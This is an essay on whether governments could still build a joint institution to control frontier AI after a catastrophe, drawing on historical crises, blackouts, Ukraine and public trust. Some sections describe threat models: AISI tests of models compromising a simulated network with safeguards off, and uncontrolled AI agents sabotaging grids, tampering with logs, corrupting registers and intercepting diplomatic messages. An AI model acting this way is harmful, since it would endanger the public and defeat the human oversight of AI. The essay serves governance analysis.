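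Governments responded quickly to the 2008 financial crisis. Leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, met in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In April 2009 they turned an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators. By the end of 2010, regulators had agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. They also began to publish a list of banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. Banks that score above a set threshold face closer supervision and must hold extra capital.

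These arrangements left sovereignty with national governments. The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations, and Basel III binds a bank only once its country writes the standard into domestic rules. Most of the big financial centres, including the United States, China and the European Union, have adopted it, but each can soften or delay parts of it, and several have.

Wilkinson and colleagues think the response worked partly because regulators understood how the trouble was spreading and could agree on a diagnosis, whereas governments never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. That is plausible, but a body like the Financial Stability Board would be a weak model for controlling frontier AI. Countries can usually protect themselves to some extent when another is lax about bank capital, but their restraint on AI may achieve nothing if one country secretly trains a system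 far more powerful than anyone else's.

### The Second World War

The Second World War is the hardest case for premise 3. Most estimates of the death toll exceed 50 million, including about 27 million Soviet citizens. Bombing and ground fighting wrecked cities, railways and factories from France to Japan. Yet by the end of 1945 governments had founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which suggests that severe harm does not automatically leave governments unable to act.

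The UN and the IMF also had some authority over their members. Every UN member promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and IMF members agreed to consult the Fund before changing their exchange rates and to get its consent for large changes. But the Security Council's five permanent members each had a veto, so the Council could never act against the states most capable of starting another world war.

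Defenders of premise 3 can reply that the planning began before the war ended. Forty-four governments agreed on the IMF and the World Bank at Bretton Woods in July 1944. Officials from the main Allied powers drafted an outline of the United Nations in Washington that autumn. Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, seven weeks before Japan announced its surrender.

This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the governments that planned before the war ended had already suffered much of the damage. By the summer of 1944, the Soviet Union had lost many millions of people and Britain had spent much of its wealth. Their governments worked on the new institutions amid this destruction, which if anything strengthens the objection.

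The Second World War lasted six years, which gave officials time to learn from the failings of the League of Nations while they drafted its replacement. A catastrophe that did most of its harm in a week would leave governments no such time.

The United States, the least damaged of the major powers, led the work of building new institutions after the Second World War. About 400,000 Americans died in the war, roughly 0.3% of the population, whereas the Soviet Union lost about one person in seven. Fischer notes that North America was beyond the reach of enemy bombers, and that in 1945 no other country had the industry, wealth and scientific talent to make nuclear weapons. The same advantages helped the United States build the new institutions. It hosted the founding conferences of the UN and the IMF, made the largest contribution to the Fund, and lent money to Britain. The world still had plenty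 of capacity in 1945, most of it in the United States, whose government wanted the new institutions to succeed.

Britain's experience shows that a damaged country could find it much harder to meet the obligations of membership than to join. The American loan required Britain to let holders of pounds exchange them freely for dollars from July 1947. Britain did so for about five weeks, then suspended the arrangement because its dollar reserves were draining so fast. It had been able to sign the agreement but did not have enough dollars to carry it out, which is the difficulty that premise 4 describes.

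The defeat of Germany and Japan also mattered, because the Allies occupied both countries and could act without their consent. The war had ended by the time the new institutions started work, whereas the cause of an AI catastrophe might still be active.

Together, American leadership and the Allied victory explain most of what happened. They don't contradict premise 3, but they narrow it to the claim that severe harm reduces capacity in the places it reaches. A disaster can kill tens of millions of people and still leave the world able to found new institutions if it spares at least one state with the means and the desire to found them. A disaster would have to disable the United States or China to block a joint body through damage alone, since the body needs both.

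The closest thing to pooling after the Second World War came from former enemies that had suffered badly in it. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel industries, the basis of arms production, under a common High Authority whose decisions bound companies directly.

But they did so six years after the fighting stopped, and after American aid had helped pay for their recovery. Their willingness (*W*) lasted long enough for both repair (*R*) and negotiation (*N*). Nobody knows whether willingness to pool frontier AI would last six years. AI would also keep changing during that time, whereas European steelmaking changed relatively little.

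### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to pool national powers in the 1940s failed, for reasons that had little to do with damage. In March 1946, a committee on controlling atomic energy, led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, concluded that inspectors could not make the world safe while each country ran its own nuclear industry. It therefore recommended that an international authority own or operate every activity that led to bomb material.

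Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946 (Williams 2005). Williams calls the plan revolutionary. Under it, an international authority would have managed or owned all dangerous nuclear activities and controlled the world's uranium and thorium. The authority could also have punished violators, and no state could have vetoed the punishment. Once the system worked, the United States would have stopped making atomic bombs, destroyed those it had and shared what it knew.

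Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and only then discuss controls. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The US Department of Energy nevertheless describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, though the talks continued for much longer.

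Both the United States and the Soviet Union had the capacity to reach an agreement. The commission held about 200 sessions. The United States had the money and the experts, and the Soviet Union, despite its losses, tested an atomic bomb in 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had expected that to take up to 20 years. The Soviet Union found the resources for a crash weapons programme even though it was badly damaged, which suggests that governments may use whatever capacity they have left to race each other.

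Stalin had little interest in sharing control of atomic energy. Fischer reports that Stalin decided within days of Hiroshima to launch a full bomb programme, and did not intend to let the Americans keep their weapons until a new agency was working. The Soviet papers collected in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe agreement was possible or even desirable.

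The United States was hardly more trusting. In July 1946, during the talks, Congress passed a law forbidding the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had.

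The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are evidence against expecting a terrible event to produce cooperation. About 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki had died by the end of 1945, which showed plainly what the technology could do. But the victims lived in a defeated country, and the two states that had to agree were the United States, which had dropped the bombs, and the Soviet Union, which did not yet have any. Stalin is said to have been shaken by Hiroshima, and he responded by putting the head of his secret police in charge of the Soviet bomb programme. His response fits Tan's model, in which a larger possible loss does not slow a race.

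AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that make it harder to put under shared control. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development, that AI is already useful throughout the economy, and that outsiders can detect a nuclear test far more easily than a dangerous computation. A state also gains less from extra nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Other conditions were worse in 1946, when the rivals knew less about each other and had economic systems that could not be reconciled. I think the differences that make AI harder to control matter more.

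### Uneven damage

While the UN talks continued, the United States also tried to control the bomb by controlling the supply of uranium. In October 1946, one of its delegates suggested that America and its allies should hold so much of the world's uranium that other countries "must pay the price of admission", which meant renouncing nuclear weapons. According to Fischer, a joint agency of the United States, Britain and Canada bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc for several years. The policy did not stop the Soviet test in 1949, and in 1963 South Africa departed from it by selling uranium to France without safeguards.

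A state that comes through a disaster in much better shape than its rivals has the same temptation to set terms for them instead of sharing control. A simple bargain with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two states are in an AI race, and winning is worth 100 to either of them. A joint project is worth 120 in total because it avoids the cost and danger of racing. If each state has an even chance of winning, it can expect 50 from the race, but it would get 60 from an equal split of the joint project.

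Now suppose that a disaster cripples one state's data centres and raises the other's chance of winning to 90%. The undamaged state can expect 90 from racing, so it has no reason to accept 60. The damaged state can expect only 10 and would accept anything more. They can still make a deal, but it must give the undamaged state between 90 and 110 of the 120. In general, a state will accept a share *s* of a joint project worth *J* only if *sJ* is greater than *pV*, its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize.

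At the Bretton Woods talks, John Maynard Keynes, negotiating for Britain, wanted an international clearing union that would issue its own currency and put pressure on countries with large trade surpluses as well as on those in debt. The United States had the largest surplus and most of the money, and the IMF followed the American design much more closely than his. The 2008 financial crisis harmed the big economies more evenly, but poorer countries still had little say. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that states left out of the negotiations had the new rules imposed on them.

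An imposed arrangement could still reduce the danger from AI. If one state controlled nearly all the working compute, it could stop everyone else from training frontier systems, with far less agreement than a joint body would need. But it would probably keep its own programme, and other states would have strong reasons to restart theirs once they recovered. The dominant state would expect this and so be even less willing to give up its lead.

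Equal harm would avoid this problem but would leave no undamaged power to help the others. The most favourable case might be a disaster that frightens both the US and Chinese governments, does similar but limited damage to both countries, and leaves other rich countries able to help.

### What a handful of cases can show

The five cases here were chosen for their contrasts, so they cannot show how often a catastrophe produces a new institution. People remember Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because treaties followed, and the many disasters that led to nothing are harder to list. A sample of well-known disasters will therefore tend to overstate how often treaties follow. Including the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted, reduces this bias only a little.

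We also cannot tell from these cases which causes mattered. The ozone talks had an existing forum, a clear scientific explanation, a cheap substitute and no strategic race, and any of these might explain why they succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the case they studied as a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They advise readers to learn more from how people formed beliefs and made decisions at each stage than from the outcome.

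A single case can still disprove a general claim. States accepted binding international limits on ozone-depleting chemicals before great harm occurred, so such harm is not always necessary. Great harm does not always prevent new institutions either, since governments built some after the Second World War. The Baruch Plan shows that two governments with enough capacity to negotiate can still fail to agree.

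None of the cases gives a figure for the disabling threshold, because the leading powers never all lost the ability to govern at once. The war came closest, but it left the American mainland intact.

None of these governments faced an adversary that could take over the network they were using to negotiate. Neither radioactive fallout nor bad mortgages could forge or block messages between governments. In 1945, the Americans read the cables of many delegations at the conference that founded the UN, but the delegates could still talk to one another in person. AI agents with control of communications systems might be able to read, alter and block messages between capitals at the same time, and no government has yet had to found an institution under those conditions.

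## Loss of power, communications and computing

A government's telephones, payment systems and data centres all run on electricity, so a long blackout could disable them without a direct attack. Blackouts are therefore some of the best evidence on premise 3, that severe harm reduces governments' capacity to act. The worst recent ones either ended within a day or struck places that could get help from undamaged neighbours, and national governments kept working throughout. A blackout of several weeks across both the United States and China, which has never happened, would be much worse.

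### How a blackout reaches a ministry

If power failed across a large country at noon on a Monday, ministries, hospitals and data centres would run on batteries until their diesel generators started. Electric trains would stop and traffic lights would go out immediately, so officials away from their desks would have trouble getting back. Most shops could no longer take cards, and cash machines would stop working.

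Mobile phone service usually lasts until the afternoon or evening. Many masts have no generator and only a few hours of battery power, and those still working soon become overloaded because so many people are calling at once. Ministers with satellite phones or dedicated radios can still talk to each other, but they can't reach most of the people who would carry out their orders.

The water supply fails more slowly, because tanks and hilltop reservoirs keep up the pressure for perhaps a day after the pumps stop. Once they are empty, offices have no working toilets, and data centres that use water for cooling have to cut their load or shut down.

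A few days after the power fails, the main problem is diesel. A typical generator has enough fuel on site for one to three days, and getting more depends on systems that have already failed. Depots need electricity to pump fuel into tankers, dispatchers need to reach drivers, and suppliers want payment. Ministries compete with hospitals, waterworks and phone companies for the same deliveries, and whoever allocates the fuel may not know how much each of them has left.

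After a week without power, many officials would be looking for food and water for their own families. *What Happens During a Blackout* (Petermann et al., 2011), a study for the German parliament, concluded that the authorities could no longer supply the public with essential goods after only a few days of a large blackout.

Lawful decision-makers would probably last longest of the eight capacities that a joint body needs. By the second week, inspectors would struggle to reach a data centre, and the treasury might have no way to pay them.

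Backup power at a single site also does not guarantee working communications. Data centres in Spain and Portugal stayed on during the blackout of April 2025, yet *SPARC* (2026), a study of how Europe's internet depends on its electricity, reports that traffic fell by 33–70% at four large exchanges where networks connect to each other. The disruption reached networks as far away as Angola. When an exchange runs out of backup power, traffic moves to other sites, which helps only if those sites are not on the same failing grid. According to the study, nobody had properly measured the internet's dependence on electricity, because power engineers and internet researchers work with separate data.

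Communications can stay poor after the emergency ends. *The Role of Legacy Mobile Networks in Infrastructure Resilience* (2025) tracked mobile service through the 2024 floods in southern Brazil. In the worst-hit cities, the median connection speed fell from 119.5 megabits per second before the flood to 101.2 at its height and 69.5 during the recovery. A phone call needs far less than that, so officials could still have talked to each other. Sending camera footage from a data centre to foreign inspectors would have been harder.

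### Restarting a grid

Most large power stations can't start without electricity from outside, which they need for their pumps, fans and controls. After a total grid collapse, operators begin with the few that can, usually hydroelectric dams and some gas turbines. Each one powers a stretch of line and then a small group of customers, forming an island of working grid. Supply and demand have to match closely at every step or the island collapses. Once several islands are stable, operators synchronize them and join them.

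Restoring power requires constant communication between control rooms, power stations and substations. During a blackout, their data links and the substation switches run on batteries. If operators restore a district before its batteries run out, the job gets progressively easier because more equipment has mains power again. If the batteries run out first, crews have to drive to each substation, work the switches by hand and report back over phones that may be dead. A blackout that outlasts the batteries is therefore likely to go on for much longer. Better backup systems can give operators more time before that happens.

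Restarting a power grid is much easier when a neighbouring country still has electricity. After the 2025 blackout, Spain and Portugal restarted their grids using their own hydroelectric stations and electricity from France and Morocco. If a blackout covered a whole continent, no neighbour would have electricity to supply.

An attacker who still had access to the control systems could undo each step taken to restore power. In 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and had the power back within about six hours. Companies that have automated more of their grid may not have enough trained people to do the same.

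### How long real outages last

| Outage | What failed | Area | Time to restore | Main reason for the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | All mains electricity | Continental Spain and Portugal | 12 to 16 hours | Intact equipment and powered neighbours |
| CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Worldwide | About ten days for nearly all | Technicians had to repair many machines by hand |
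| Hurricane Maria, September 2017 | The grid and about 95% of mobile masts | Puerto Rico | About 11 months for the last customers | Wrecked lines on a distant island |

The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting faults, including poor voltage control, that made generators disconnect one after another. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds, and power was restored in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Some early restart attempts failed, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, convened the National Security Council and addressed the country that evening. The repair time (*R* in the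 earlier inequality) was less than a day.

Investigators needed much longer to explain the blackout. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two people from unaffected operators. It published the facts after five months and its conclusions on the causes after almost eleven. The Sun (Malaysia) quotes the chair of ENTSO-E's board as saying that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack. The blackout was an accident in a region with working laboratories and cooperative companies. If AI agents had caused it and tampered with the logs, the panel might have taken even longer, and the public's willingness to act (*W*) could have run out before anyone proved what had happened.

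A fault in one piece of software can reach most of the world at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to a program that runs deep inside Windows, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed could not download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states had trouble taking calls.

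Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Their owners still had electricity and telephones, and CrowdStrike accurately explained the cause within hours. An attacker could also have erased the disks. Repairs would then have required backups and far more technicians.

Equipment damage most clearly separates an outage of hours from one of months. In Puerto Rico, the hurricane had torn down much of the grid, and crews and materials had to come by sea or air. The federal government in Washington was unaffected. A large transformer often takes two years or more to replace even in normal times, so an attack that destroyed many of them across a continent would cause an outage more like Puerto Rico's than Spain's.

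### Ukraine

Ukraine is the best evidence that a government can keep working through prolonged damage to its infrastructure. About an hour before the Russian invasion of 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Parliament still met that day and approved martial law. Four days later Ukraine applied to join the European Union, and by July its officials had negotiated a deal with Turkey and the UN to ship grain through the Black Sea.

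Attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure got worse in autumn 2022. On 23 November, missile strikes cut all of the country's nuclear power stations off from the grid and blacked out much of the country. Engineers restored some power to every region within about a day but had to ration it for months. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, a mobile operator with 24 million customers. The company took eight days to restore all its services. A year later, another cyberattack shut down the state registers of property, businesses and births for about a month.

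None of this stopped Ukraine's government from passing laws, paying soldiers or bargaining with other states. Of the eight capacities, it lost records and communications for days or weeks at a time, then recovered them. This is strong evidence that a state with a badly damaged grid can still negotiate. The register attack also suggests that keeping a chip register would be the duty that suffers most, since a country that loses its property records for a month might lose its chip register too.

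However, Ukraine had a lot of outside help. SpaceX's satellites replaced lost internet connections, and foreign data centres held copies of government records, after parliament legalised storing them abroad a week before the invasion. Ukraine connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022, and other countries sent transformers. Foreign governments and lenders also provided more than $30 billion for its budget that year. A disaster that disabled the United States, Europe and China together would leave nobody to provide this kind of help.

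Cyberattacks also caused a fairly small part of the damage in Ukraine, and missiles did most of the lasting harm to the grid. Research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cited in a Just Security essay, found that Russian cyber operations became much less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion. The hackers had used up the tools they had prepared and turned to cruder methods. Ukraine shows that a state can survive the cyberattacks that these human teams carried out, but an AI attacker might not run out of tools in the same way.

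### Food after a global loss of infrastructure

If the damage were worldwide and lasted a year or more, food could become a bigger problem than communications. Modern farms need diesel, fertiliser and pesticides, and the factories that make them need electricity. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn et al., 2025) models what would happen to trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide about 60% of the calories people eat.

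Jehn and colleagues' infrastructure scenario uses yield estimates from an earlier statistical study by Moersdorf and colleagues. In the first year, while farmers ration the remaining stocks of fuel and chemicals, yields fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. They fall by 35–48% once those stocks are gone. Industrial farming regions in Europe and the Americas lose the most, while most African countries lose less because their farmers use fewer of these supplies. Jehn and colleagues then reduced each country's exports in line with its harvest and calculated the effect on importers. Most countries lost between a quarter and half of their imports of these crops.

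If a hypothetical country grows half its grain and imports the rest, a 40% fall in its harvest and a 35% fall in its imports would leave it with 62.5% of its usual supply (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.65). People could survive on that if the government diverted grain to them from livestock, which eat roughly a third of the world's cereals. But officials would have to find the grain, move it and ration it fairly, with little fuel and poor communications, which would leave them little time for an AI treaty.

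The model estimates how lower harvests affect trade, so it leaves out wrecked ports, idle ships and failed payments. The true loss of imports could easily be greater. Governments might also ban exports to feed their own people, but farmers would adapt by growing different crops or using more manual labour. By contrast, *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) assumes that farming in the United States stops completely while all other infrastructure stays intact, and examines whether the country could make food in other ways in time. An AI catastrophe that took down the grid would remove much of the industry needed to do this.

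This is the clearest way that losing infrastructure could push governments past the disabling threshold for years. It requires a global grid failure lasting many months, far worse than anything in the table above. Harvests would also take months to fall, so governments with a draft agreement ready might sign it before hunger became their main concern.

### Could AI cause a long outage?

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, describes a test in which two OpenAI models had to take over the simulated computer network of an invented research company. The network, Zero Energy, is AISI's hardest, with strong security controls and no deliberately weak route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6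 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. At that price, someone could attack 1,000 similar networks for $168,000, enough to hire perhaps one or two skilled human hackers for a year.

Several test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was monitoring or defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models access to some internal systems from the start. But the models had no internet access, and the small network offered fewer ways in than a real company's would. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what these models can do.

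Keeping a country's power off for weeks would be much harder than breaking into a company's office network. An attacker would have to get from the office computers to the equipment that controls the grid, do this at many companies at once, and then either destroy machinery or keep shutting it down as engineers restarted it. AI models have some ability to do the first step. In earlier AISI tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial controls, in 3 of 10 attempts, though the simulated network had no defenders.

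Human hackers have mostly failed to cause lasting damage on a national scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons: attackers can't predict the effects of an operation with much confidence, secrecy rules hinder the use of the best tools, and few states can assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI mainly to ease the shortage of experts, which he considers the most restrictive of the three, and to affect the other two less.

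His paper is about states that choose to attack. AI agents that nobody controls would have no secrecy rules to follow and might not care whether an attack spread further than planned. They would also be harder to deter. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the security executive Kevin Mandia thinks fear of American retaliation will probably keep hackers from causing blackouts. Threatening sanctions or air strikes works on a government, but the threat has no obvious target if no government is in charge of the attacker. So the restraints that have protected grids from states could be weaker against uncontrolled AI agents.

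AI's effects on real networks have so far been much less dramatic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The centre's own notice, *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026), warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to the centre's head, Richard Horne, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Whether a weeks-long outage becomes likely depends a lot on whether grid companies install those fixes before attackers use the flaws.

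An AI attacker could also do serious harm without cutting the power. In *Red Kraken*, a war game by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an AI agent played China and attacked American military logistics. It first disrupted the logistics systems, then corrupted the data that planners used to schedule cargo. The same tactic could put false entries in a treaty's chip register, which would send inspectors to the wrong buildings even if they still had power, flights and money.

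### Losing compute

Losing compute, unlike the other losses a disaster might cause, also has benefits. A shared AI project needs large data centres, but so do rival national programmes and anyone trying to train a more dangerous system. If half the world's AI chips no longer worked, a government that wanted everyone to stop developing AI would have much less development to stop.

Without power, communications and computing, governments would also lose access to AI when they had many uses for it, such as searching damaged systems for intruders, writing software fixes or translating messages between negotiators. Agencies that had come to depend on AI for this work might have too few people left who could do it unaided.

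Losing chips would hinder training more than it would hinder a dangerous system that was already trained, because running a system takes far less compute than training it. The world had about 20 million frontier AI chips by the Epoch AI count described earlier. Suppose a disaster destroyed 90% of them and a dangerous system needed 16 chips for each copy. The loss would cripple a joint project and most frontier training, but the remaining two million chips could still run 125,000 copies of the dangerous system. Governments might choose to switch off those chips too, but that would also do harm.

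#### A regional loss of data centres

Where the loss occurs matters because AI data centres are clustered in a few countries. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers and China had 15%. Its list covered only 10–20% of the world total, so the true shares could be quite different. Within the United States, the biggest cluster of data centres of all kinds is in northern Virginia, and data centres used about a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023. Data centres can also disturb the grid they depend on. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia made about 60 of them switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which suddenly left the grid with 1,500 megawatts more supply than demand.

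The country has three largely separate grids, with large AI sites on each, so a blackout on one would leave many data centres running. A worse disaster might disable 60% of American AI compute. With the 2025 shares, and world compute set at 100, the change would look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 30 |
| China | 15 | 15 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 10 |
| World | 100 | 55 |
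| American lead over China | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The earlier bargaining example can show how this would affect negotiations. In it, winning the race was worth 100 and a joint project 120. If each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute, the United States would have wanted at least 83 of the 120 before the disaster and would accept 67 after it. China's minimum would rise from 17 to 33. A deal is possible both times, but the terms shift in China's favour, and Beijing might prefer to wait and see whether its rival recovers. American leaders might hurry to rebuild before agreeing to anything.

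The delay to AI development could be fairly short. After a 60% loss of American compute, a training run that had used all of it would take two and a half times as long, so a three-month run would take seven and a half months. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to a third each year, as in the trend described earlier, they would make up for the loss in about ten months. Progress would probably be slower than this, since researchers need spare compute to test new algorithms.

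#### A regional loss of chip factories

Chip factories are even more clustered. Estimates from the early 2020s suggest that Taiwan made about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, nearly all of them at one company, TSMC. TSMC's new plants in Arizona have begun to reduce Taiwan's share, but in 2025 the company still sent many of their chips to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to memory.

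A brief interruption does little harm to chip production. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its factory equipment working again within ten hours. Replacing a destroyed factory takes much longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached full-scale production there in late 2024, even with every supplier intact and the American government helping to pay.

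Losing Taiwan's chip factories would leave all existing chips running. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody could replace them, 86% would still work after three years. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, each remaining chip could by then do the work of 27 at the start, so together they could train systems that would have needed about 23 times the original compute. That estimate is probably too high, for the reason already given, but it shows that a chip shortage would slow frontier AI without stopping it.

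The loss of the chip factories would in some ways make a joint body's work easier. Production of new chips would stop, as it would under the moratorium that Barnett and colleagues proposed, so inspectors would have a fixed stock to find. But the surviving chips would become much more valuable, and a government that could not buy replacements would have more reason to hide the ones it had.

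## Loss of authority, expertise and public trust

After a disaster, a government could still have electricity, networks and chips but be unable to build a joint body with other governments. It also needs a lawful chain of command, a public that believes official statements, some trust from other governments, and people who understand the AI systems. It can lose any one of these and keep the others. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet chain of command was able to evacuate a city within two days, but foreign governments had good reason to doubt what Moscow told them.

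### Who can lawfully decide

Constitutions name successors, so the chain of command is hard to break. In April 2010 a plane crash killed Poland's president, the head of its central bank and its top military commanders. The speaker of parliament became acting president the same day, and Poles had elected a new president by early July.

Haiti's line of succession failed after gunmen murdered President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. Most legislators' terms had already run out, the head of the supreme court had recently died of COVID-19, and two men claimed to be prime minister. The dispute lasted almost two weeks and ended only after a group of foreign ambassadors backed one of them. Until then, other countries could not be sure who could make binding agreements on Haiti's behalf.

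The United States and China have far stronger institutions and, like most large states, continuity-of-government plans for losing a leader. An AI catastrophe would be more likely to cut their leaders off than to kill them all. Lower-ranking officials would then have trouble proving that their orders were authorised. An official who tells foreign inspectors that they may enter a data centre, for example, would have to convince the guards that someone with authority had agreed.

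### How long a rally lasts

Support for leaders often rises after a shock, which political scientists call a rally effect. Just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, 51% of Americans approved of President George W. Bush. *Rally Effect of 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Virtually Gone* (Moore, 2002) reports that his approval soon reached 90%, the highest that the polling company Gallup had ever recorded, and was still 66% a year later. Trust in the federal government faded faster, losing more than three-quarters of its gain within a year. According to Gallup (2001), the rally after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 lasted only eight weeks, and the one at the start of the 1991 Gulf War lasted 41.

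COVID-19 produced a smaller rally in the United States, mostly among Republicans. In Pew Research Center polls, trust in the federal government rose between March 2019 and April 2020 from 21% to 36% among Republicans, whose president was in office, but only from 14% to 18% among Democrats (Bell, 2025, *Public Trust in Government*). In Europe, Kritzinger and colleagues (2021), in *‘Rally round the flag’*, found a strong rally in Austria but none at the start of the pandemic in France, where political polarisation may have prevented one.

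Studies that survey the same people repeatedly show more clearly how opinions change. For *Rally ‘round the flag effects are not for all*, Colloca, Roccato and Russo (2024) surveyed the same Italians seven times between June 2019 and October 2022. Trust in parties, parliament and local government had risen by April 2020, then fell below its original level. Drawing on earlier research, they estimate that such rallies in trust usually last two to eight months.

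In Germany, the rise in public trust lasted longer. *From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) compared the survey answers of 6,501 Germans before and during the pandemic. Average trust in nine institutions rose by about a third of a standard deviation in the first year and was still high in early 2021. By the second year it had fallen below its pre-pandemic level, mainly because people had lost faith in the police and the media, though trust in the government and parliament stayed slightly higher than before the pandemic.

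These durations give a rough idea of how long leaders could ask for large sacrifices. A treaty agreed as quickly as the ones after Chernobyl would take five months, so eight months would leave three for repairs, while two months would be too short even for the treaty.

A surge in support for a leader after a crisis is only an indirect measure of the public's willingness to pool national AI programmes, because people can support a president without wanting to give up their own country's programme. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Americans gave their leaders unusual freedom to act, and the leaders used it to go to war. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks, with only one vote against.

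### Fukushima

Public trust in Japan's government fell after the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's cooling, and three reactors melted down. Associated Press' *Poll* describes a Fuji Television survey from the following months, in which 81% of voters did not trust the government's information about the accident. Pew Research Center's *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (2012) describes a telephone survey of 700 adults a year after the accident. Eighty per cent disapproved of the government's handling of the plant, up from 69% the previous spring.

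| Crisis | Measure | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 attacks | Americans who usually trust the federal government | 42% (July 2000) | 60% (October 2001) | 46% (September 2002) |
| COVID-19 in the United States | Same question | 17% (March 2019) | 27% (April 2020) | 20% (August 2020) |
| COVID-19 in Germany | Trust in nine institutions, on a scale of 1 to 4 | Baseline | 0.14 higher (2020/21) | 0.09 lower (2021/22) |
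| Fukushima | Japanese who call the national government a good influence | 50% (2007) | No figure | 12% (spring 2012) |

The accident can't explain the whole fall in the last row, because Japan also went through a deep recession and five changes of prime minister between the two polls. Some institutions also kept the public's trust. The share of people who thought the armed forces had a good influence on the country rose from 67% to 89% after they led much of the rescue work, while only 4% thought the same of TEPCO, the company that owned the plant. A government that people no longer believe might still be able to convince them with the help of an institution they trust.

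Distrust of Japan's nuclear authorities lasted for years after the Fukushima accident. Japan set up a new regulator in 2012, but surveys reported in Nakagawa (2017) found that the public did not consider it trustworthy. Ten years after the accident, the loss of trust in the state and the power companies was still a main theme of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021). But trust in the government as a whole can recover. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), the share of Japanese people with fairly high trust in their government rose by 22 percentage points between 2021 and 2025.

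### What makes trust rise or fall

Blame alone does not prevent the public from rallying behind its leaders. In September 2001, Gallup found that almost eight in ten Americans thought airport security deserved a great deal or a moderate amount of blame for the attacks. Bush's approval reached its record high in the same weeks. But Americans also had a foreign enemy to unite against.

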